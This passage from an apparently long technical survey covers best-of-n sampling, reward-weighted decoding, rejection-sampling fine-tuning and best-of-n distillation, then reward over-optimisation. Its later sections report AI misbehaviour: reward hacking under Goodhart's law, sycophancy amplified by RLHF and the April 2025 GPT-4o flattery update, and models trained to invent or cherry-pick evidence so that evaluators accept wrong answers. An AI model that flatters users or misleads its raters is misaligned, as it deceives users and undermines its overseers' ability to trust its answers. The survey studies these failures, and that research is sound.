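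Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They measured success by the true win rate against the reference model, and measured the reward model's error by how often it misorders pairs of ordinary answers. Under these assumptions, they proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n has the best possible worst-case guarantee, apart from a logarithmic factor.

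The papers disagree because they use different objectives, expected reward and win rate. An answer better than 99% of the reference model's answers wins 99% of comparisons with them. A much rarer and better answer can add at most one percentage point to that win rate, but it could have a hundred times the reward. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on such rare answers, which barely affect the win rate. When an answer is either right or wrong, expected reward and win rate rank policies identically, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

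The second paper also changes how to judge the reward model. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n returns. Counting misordered pairs avoids this problem and is closer to how developers train reward models.

Even a well-tuned best-of-n gets worse if n grows too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant. It draws n samples, keeps the top 1/M by score and returns one of them at random. With M = 5 and n = 1,000, it picks from the 200 highest-scoring samples. In the example with D, the top fifth consists almost entirely of C, so the variant returns D about 0.5% of the time and the average true reward is 1.99. M sets how selective the method is, and increasing n only makes the selection more precise. Developers still have to tune M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where the decline at large n is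 not a concern.

Both guarantees are too weak for a developer to use in choosing n. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss in win rate is proportional to n × e × ln(1/e), where e is the share of misordered pairs. If the reward model misorders 10% of pairs, this expression exceeds 1 from n = 5 onwards, but a loss in win rate cannot exceed 1. The choice of objective matters more in practice. Win rate is reasonable for a chatbot whose answers differ mainly in quality, but it counts a loss the same whether the answer is harmful or slightly clumsy.

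### Choosing at random in proportion to the score

Soft best-of-n also draws n samples, but it picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β) instead of taking the best. This approximates π*, the policy RLHF aims for, without any training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the distance to π* shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n.

With β = 1 and four samples, the toy model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.262, 0.338 and 0.401. The distance from the target (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) falls from 0.32 nats with one sample to 0.04 with four. The average reward is 1.14 at 0.15 nats from the reference, about the same as best-of-2, which uses half the samples. The advantage of soft selection is that a developer can set β to any value for each request, and extra samples bring the result closer to π* instead of pushing it further from the reference model. With a very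 small β, however, π* makes some answers far more common than the reference model does, so approximating it can take an enormous number of samples.

Soft selection still relies on the reward model being right. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine scores from several models in a weighted sum called a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP). The method learns the weights, which can be negative, from a small set of questions with known answers. In a test with multiple-choice questions about images, one artificial reward model was wrong more often than chance, and the method learned to count its high scores as evidence against an answer.

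For mathematics, they pooled four small language models and used each model's average log-probability per token as its score. They set the weights on 200 GSM8K problems and tested on the other 1,119. The table gives average accuracy for 20 to 200 samples. The best-of-n column shows the best of several simple scoring rules, and the last column gives the accuracy from choosing the answer with the highest weighted score.

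| Model that writes the answers | One sample | Best-of-n | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Reranking itself accounts for most of the improvement over a single sample, and the learned weights add at most 3.4 points. When Gemma wrote the answers, the score from Phi-3.5, the strongest model, had more than three times the weight of any other, so it largely determined which answer was selected. A single answer from Phi-3.5 was still more accurate than anything the pool could select from the three weaker models.

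### Adapting the rule to the prompt

Exponential weights work well when the reward model is reliable, but the linear weights of the χ² rule are safer when it is not. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose between the two for each prompt. According to their theory, exponential weights are better when high scores are rare, because linear weights would seldom select the few outstanding answers. Linear weights are better when many candidates score close to the maximum, because strongly favouring the highest score then risks selecting an overrated answer for little gain.

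Their method first scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. It estimates how crowded the top of the range is from roughly the √n highest scores, and uses the result to set a number α between 1 and 2. The weight of an answer with score r is then

[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ controls the strength of selection. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight, and at α = 2 it is linear. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1.0 has 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times under the linear rule.

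Hsu and colleagues tested the method with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models and four reward models. As n grew, the reward model's score typically kept rising under best-of-n and soft best-of-n, but true accuracy began to fall. The linear rule avoided this fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached a higher accuracy than the linear rule and maintained it as n grew. However, its estimate of the top of the range can be unreliable with fewer than 50 samples, which is more than would be practical for many applications.

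### Stopping early

Some methods aim to get the benefit of many samples without generating all of them in full. Beirami and colleagues mention speculative rejection, which scores unfinished answers and abandons the weakest. Starting 16 answers of 400 tokens and dropping half of them after 100 tokens takes 4,000 tokens instead of 6,400. However, a reward model trained on complete answers may give too low a score to an answer that starts slowly but would end well.

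Another option is to sample answers one at a time until one reaches a set score, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. With a threshold of 2, the toy model always returns C, after five samples on average. Best-of-5 also uses five samples, but its average reward is only 1.64. However, best-of-n can earn more reward for a given distance from the reference. With a threshold of 1, rewind-and-repeat earns 1.40 at 0.69 nats from the reference, while best-of-4 earns 1.53 at 0.56 nats.

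A fixed threshold is also hard to set for real prompts, because scores are not comparable between prompts. If no likely answer reaches the threshold, the software keeps sampling until it hits some other limit. Even in the toy example with a threshold of 2, about one request in ten needs more than ten samples.

### Scoring during generation

The software can also use scores to steer an answer while the model writes it. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes several versions of the next passage, the software keeps the most promising one, and the model continues from there. Choosing among four versions of each of three passages explores more possibilities than choosing among four complete answers, for the same number of tokens. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise best-of-n generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence to ordinary best-of-n with an n about ten times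 smaller.

Controlled decoding applies the same idea to every token. The developer samples complete answers from the reference model, scores them and trains a small value model, like the one in PPO, to predict the scores. At each step, the software multiplies each possible next token's probability by exp(predicted score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose again that A begins with "No", while B and C begin with "Yes". The expected reward is 0 after "No" and 1.4 after "Yes", so with β = 1 the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.80. Applying the same rule to the rest of the answer gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.198, 0.285 and 0.517. These are close to π*, even though the model has written only one answer. They differ slightly because the average reward after "Yes" understates the value of being able to steer towards C later.

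In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared controlled decoding with ARGS, another method that uses rewards to adjust next-token probabilities. On one of two prompt sets, controlled decoding raised Qwen3-8B's average reward from 2.76 to 3.09, and ARGS raised it to 3.23. On the same prompts, ARGS raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average from −0.24 to 1.87, but controlled decoding did not improve that model's average on either set. ARGS took about 14 seconds per prompt, so steering token by token can be slow even when the model writes only one answer.

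They also tried to improve both methods by changing the rewards. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user's rewards for them are 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises this to 69%. With just two answers, dividing β by three would have the same effect. With more answers, their method sets a separate threshold for each prompt and pushes rewards above it towards a fixed maximum and rewards below it towards zero.

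This raised Qwen3-8B's average reward on the first set of prompts to 3.23 with controlled decoding and 3.33 with ARGS. The same reward model both steered and scored the answers, so higher averages alone don't show that the answers were better. As a separate check, GPT-4 rated the new answers at least as good as those of the unmodified methods 67% of the time on average. That figure counts ties as wins, so it overstates the advantage.

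## Imitating selected or labelled outputs

Best-of-n reranking requires extra samples for every request. A developer can avoid this by running best-of-n once on a set of training prompts and fine-tuning the model on the selected answers. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, and the preferences only determine which text the model imitates.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, described a loop with three steps:

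1. Sample n answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with a reward model and keep the best one.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers and return to step 1.

The steps run separately, so the developer loads one model at a time, while PPO typically needs four at once. As in best-of-n, the scale of the scores doesn't matter. People can also read the kept answers before training and may notice if the reward model favours something odd.

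Later in 2023, Google DeepMind's ReST made successive passes over the same samples, raising the score needed for selection each time. Meta used rejection sampling for Llama 2 before adding PPO. The method is still in use. Lambert's December lecture lists it as a stage between two rounds of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek R1's recipe, and the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to combine the skills of several specialised models in one.

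If the reward model is accurate and training fits the kept answers perfectly, one round with n = 4 gives the toy model the best-of-4 distribution. The next round picks the best of four answers, each already the best of four, so it gives the best-of-16 distribution.

| Rounds with n = 4 | A | B | C | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | One sample |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | Best-of-4 |
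| 2 | 0.00002 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Best-of-16 |
| 3 | Almost 0 | 0.0000006 | 0.9999994 | Best-of-64 |

Three rounds take 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. But repetition removes the limit that keeps best-of-n close to the reference model, because an answer can become four times as likely in every round. For example, the probability of the overrated answer D would rise from 0.1% to 64% after five rounds.

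*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that training on every answer that passes a pass-or-fail checker instead moves the model towards its starting distribution with the failures removed. If the checker accepts only B and C, the toy model moves to (0, 0.6, 0.4), and further rounds of perfect training don't change it.

### A policy gradient without the bad answers

If every kept answer has a reward of 1 and every discarded answer a reward of 0, the discarded answers drop out of the policy gradient. The policy gradient then equals the supervised fine-tuning gradient on the kept answers, up to a scale factor for each prompt. Ignoring the discarded answers doesn't change the average direction of the first update, because making the kept answers more likely makes the others less likely.

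The two methods diverge once the policy has moved away from the model that wrote the answers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, that imitating the kept answers maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. If only C counts as correct, the bound in the toy example is

0.2 × (1 + ln[π(C)/0.2]).

At the start, the bound and the true expected reward are both 0.2. The bound is only 0.38 when C reaches a probability of 0.5, and 0.52 when C reaches 1. Sampling a new batch makes the bound exact again, which is one reason to repeat the loop. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes another remedy, which gives an answer more weight as the policy makes it more probable.

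The source of the answers also matters. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as a policy gradient in which each example has a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability the policy gives it. A demonstration with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets a weight of 1,000. When the policy writes the answers itself, it samples improbable ones rarely enough to cancel this weight.

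*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT gives the same weight to examples the model has mastered as to those it cannot yet solve. If all four sampled answers to a prompt are correct, GRPO learns nothing from them because their rewards equal the baseline. Rejection sampling has no baseline, so it still trains on all four and makes the correct answers that happened to be sampled more likely. Over many rounds, this can make the model's answers less varied, even though the perfect rounds in the example preserved the ratio between correct answers.

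### Results against reinforcement learning

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with other methods on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. They sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per iteration and tuned every method separately. Their RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. The table shows average accuracy on three tests.

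| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | Not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, came within a point of GRPO. It learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of RAFT++'s policy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen sharply, so it was trying fewer new solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy higher and improved the later results on Llama. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that training on correct answers alone quickly reduced entropy. Training on wrong answers alone preserved entropy but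 raised the reward more slowly.

Training on wrong answers can also do harm. The REINFORCE runs used rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline, so a prompt whose four answers were all wrong only pushed probabilities down. Removing such prompts produced most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. These results come from tasks with a reliable checker. With a learned reward model, the kept answers may include some that it scores too highly. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls this the most serious problem with rejection sampling, because repeated rounds can make the model collapse around patterns that score highly.

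### Best-of-n distillation

In 2024, three teams trained models so that a single sample would follow the best-of-n distribution. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024), from one of these teams, showed that this distribution is a good target because, for long answers that almost never repeat, its win rate is within one percentage point of the highest possible at the same KL divergence.

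Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues showed in *BOND* (2024) that this target also solves an RLHF problem. Let u be an answer's percentile among the reference model's answers. If answers almost never repeat, best-of-n is the optimal policy for the reward ln u with β = 1/(n − 1), so n = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. This reward gives more weight to avoiding bad answers than to finding excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving from the 90th to the top adds only 0.11.

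BOND minimises a weighted sum of two KL divergences. SFT on best-of-n answers minimises the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ π). The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ target), mainly penalises answers that are unlikely under the target, and a policy gradient can reduce it. A toy policy that always answers C has a backward divergence of only 0.53 nats from the best-of-4 distribution, but its forward divergence is infinite because it gives A and B zero probability. When Sessa and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles, weighting the two divergences equally reduced both. It also raised the answers' percentiles about as much as using the backward divergence alone, and more than using the forward divergence alone.

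The practical version of BOND trains the policy towards the best-of-2 distribution of a slowly updated copy of itself. For each prompt, the copy writes two answers and the policy writes one. The policy learns to imitate the better of the copy's answers, and it receives a reward of −ln 16 (about −2.77) if its own answer scores below both of them. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is ln 0.5 (about −0.69).

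On Gemma 7B, this method achieved higher reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four values of β. The scores came from the reward model used in training, so they show better optimisation but not necessarily better answers. Google used the method to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO to minimise only the backward divergence. The method estimates percentiles from reference answers sampled before training, so n is just a number in the objective, and aiming for best-of-100 takes no more samples than best-of-4. On Reddit summaries judged by a larger reward model, the method beat ordinary PPO at low sampling temperatures and matched it at high ones.

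Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, avoids reinforcement learning. It samples eight answers per prompt, imitates the best and adds an IPO-style loss on the best and the worst. The theory sets the gap that this loss aims for:

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 18.1 nats for n = 8, so the developer has no β to tune. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO and IPO needed much larger changes to reach similar win rates, in some cases nearly doubling the length of answers. Both parts of the loss were necessary. Imitation alone barely improved the model, while the IPO-style loss alone could lower the probability of both answers and tended to favour very long ones.

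Amini and colleagues also got poor results from simply imitating best-of-n answers. RAFT may have done so much better in mathematics because it kept sampling from the improving model and had a reliable checker. The distillation papers differ on which method is best. Among the trained models in Amini and colleagues' test on film reviews, their method produced half of the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, while BoNBoN produced at most 7%. Best-of-n itself did better than any trained model, so distillation saved computation but lost some quality.

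### Training a model that will be reranked

Varied answers are more useful if a developer plans to rerank them. Suppose one approach works on 60% of mathematics problems and a second works on the other 40%, but a model cannot predict which one a given problem needs. With one sample, the model does best by always using the first approach, which solves 60%. With four samples and a perfect checker, always using the first approach would still solve 60%, but choosing between the two with equal probability for each sample would solve about 94%.

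In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) train a model for the result of the whole best-of-n procedure. If one answer is correct with probability p, the probability that at least one of n is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The gradient of this probability is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 32, this factor is 23 when p is 1%, 1.2 when p is 10%, and almost zero when p is 50%. Training therefore concentrates on hard prompts rather than those the model already solves half the time.

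They tested this on Gemma 2B. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the chance that at least one of 16 programs worked rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. On MATH, the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct rose from 60.0% to 67.0%.

These figures assume perfect selection. When a learned reward model selected from the original model's 32 answers to each MATH problem, its choice was correct only 26.8% of the time. Training with that reward model as the selector raised this to 30.8%. The same training also raised single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%, so training a model for reranking doesn't always make its individual answers worse.

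For preferences, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that the best policy for a given reranking procedure is the solution to an ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward. Their method replaces each score with its percentile u, estimated from 100 reference answers per prompt, and trains with PPO on a function of u. For best-of-4 they use e^(10u), which rises by about 255 between the 50th and 60th percentiles and by about 13,900 between the 90th and 100th. BOND's ln u has the opposite emphasis, rising fastest at low percentiles. Avoiding bad answers matters more when a model is sampled only once, because a reranker would discard most of them.

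Balashankar and colleagues then compared best-of-4 answers from the trained and reference models, with a larger model as the judge. Their method's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. They also trained for the case in which an attacker repeats a harmful request until the model complies. The worst of n answers matters in this case, so the transformed reward, −e^(−10u), penalises the lowest percentiles most. Training with this reward raised the win rate for the worst of several answers by up to 5%.

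### Conditional training

Conditional training keeps bad answers in the training data and labels them. In NVIDIA's SteerLM, as *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes it, one model learns to rate answers from 0 to 4 on qualities such as correctness and toxicity. The developer uses this model to label a large dataset, then fine-tunes the language model to produce each answer from the prompt and a string such as "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0". When the language model is used, the software adds the most desirable values to the prompt. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to Llama 2 70B with nine labels. Chain of Hindsight (2023) puts a worse and a better answer in the same training text, with phrases that identify them. When the trained model is used, the prompt asks for the better kind.

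Suppose a judge labels A good 10% of the time, B 50% and C 90%. A model that learns these labels perfectly gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47 when asked for a good answer, and its average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.34. Deleting every answer labelled bad and imitating the rest would give the same probabilities. Training on labels instead keeps the bad answers, from which the model can still learn about language, facts and the difference between good and bad answers. This helps when data are scarce. Labels also let a user choose a different combination of qualities for each request.

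The weakness is that the loss does not measure whether the model's own answers match the label it was given. *HelpSteer2* (2024) addresses this by sampling several answers from the SteerLM model and training it towards the distribution that a reward model implies for the requested values. Training on other models' text can also move the policy far from its starting point. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its SteerLM model diverged from the SFT model and had a very large perplexity, meaning that its text had become very improbable. The paper's own method, which conditions on written feedback about the model's own samples, stayed about as close to the SFT model as DPO did.

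Conditional training now seems uncommon as a main method. NVIDIA was still developing it in 2024, but Lambert's December 2026 overview of post-training omits it, listing DPO, PPO and rejection sampling as the ways to learn from a reward model or an AI judge.

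## What happens when the score is pushed too far

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus some error. Any method that looks for high scores therefore finds both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Random error alone makes quality improve less than the score does. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any answer's lead in score then reflects higher quality. Best-of-100 returns an answer that scores 3.5 above average but is only 1.8 better than average. Best-of-1,000 returns one that scores 4.6 above average and is 2.3 better, so choosing from more answers still helps.

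Quality falls only if the errors are worst among the highest-scoring answers. Answer D in the best-of-n example has an error of this kind, because it is rare and worthless but gets the highest score. The table shows what happens to answer D under the optimal policy for the RLHF objective.

| β | KL from π_ref (nats) | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
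| 1 | 0.33 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.23 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 3.14 | 2.42 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 6.81 | 2.99 | 0.02 |

The average score rises in every row, so a developer who watches only the score would see nothing wrong.

### The curves measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its score as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and checked the results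 with the gold reward.

The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain R in gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. The α term describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the errors offset it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

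Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right for very small movements.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same 2,000 did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it was already better before optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

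### Why KL divergence is a poor yardstick

Reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward as best-of-n at a much higher KL divergence. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Some of the policy's movement away from the reference model is unrelated to the reward. Suppose the reference model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training drifts towards "Sure" every time. The KL divergence is now 0.69 nats, but the answers are no better or worse. A well-aimed change with the same divergence can affect the model's behaviour much more. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.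 A KL budget that works for one method is therefore a poor guide for another.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the two scores, because it raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. It is plausible, though, because the penalty is the same for a nat of movement towards better answers as for a nat towards overrated ones.

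### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate score to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a loss that ignores a pair once the gap passes a fixed margin). They ran each loss with seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset.

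For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With a weak constraint, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. The win rate fell less with IPO than with the other two losses, and with the largest model it fell little or not at all. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, and the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted them about equally well.

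The usual training statistics gave little warning of the decline, because within each model size neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to poor coverage, since none of the losses stops probability from moving to answers that no pair contains. Likelihood displacement is the same effect, observed as a fall in the probability of the chosen answer. In a small artificial problem with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

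### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose an answer. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their model treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The law combines two limits:

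- Shifting the average of a normal distribution by s costs s²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats buy a gain of at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons cover about 2pM candidates for it. The best of that many draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons come within a constant factor of that limit, even when the labels are noisy.

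The budget K should grow in step with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data while a larger one risks over-optimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, whose divergence is close to log n, this means raising n in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule doesn't determine the size of the budget, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. Returns also diminish steeply. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

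To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward they could reach with best-of-n or with a reweighting that approximates π*.

A curve in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, while one in √M explained 72% to 80%. A curve in plain log M fit almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies, so the budget rule still needs a test in an RLHF run.

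### Length bias

In experiments with a gold reward model, that model's scores are taken as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out the faults in human judgements.

The best-known fault is excessive length. Longer answers are often better because they contain more, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and optimisation then makes the policy's answers longer than is useful. Gao and colleagues saw policies give very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2023 result from Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes and found that its answers became long and got worse.

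DPO has the same weakness. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a DPO-trained model's answers kept getting longer after its win rate stopped improving. In their own experiments, length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones.

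### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases it. For mild optimisation, the change in how often the policy agrees with a false belief is approximately

p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β,

where p is how often the model agreed before training and β is the KL weight.

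Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction. With β = 1, the optimal policy agrees 29% of the time, close to the 28% the formula gives. With β = 0.25, it agrees 65% of the time. That policy is only 0.47 nats from the reference, so a KL penalty does little to prevent a bias towards answers the model already gives fairly often. With the same β, a model that initially agrees only 1% of the time would reach 7%.

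Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. For each factual question in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Optimising harder, by raising n in best-of-n, amplified the reward model's existing preference, making the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

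The bias towards agreeing with the user comes from the preference data. Raters may choose the reply that feels more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as chatbot users do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

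OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. It also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user could sometimes make sycophancy worse. Many accounts go further than OpenAI and blame the thumbs data alone.

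OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic model from launching. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and trial results. Its user trials track thumbs up and down, among other things, so they are poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to get thumbs up. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and says that behaviour problems can now block a launch.

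### Convincing raters of wrong answers

A model could also learn to make its errors harder to spot. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

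PPO barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed what people believed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

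The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the story. Their programs were harder to read, and their incorrect programs more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories in the question task so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. Because the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not measure correctness, training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the writing.

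When they supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, in which the software had cut off about a third of the prompts.

Chandna and colleagues still think it plausible that RLHF can teach models to mislead people. After their correction, the original results are best read as evidence about training in which neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts. These experiments provide little evidence about ordinary RLHF on questions that a reward model can check.

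### What the remedies achieve

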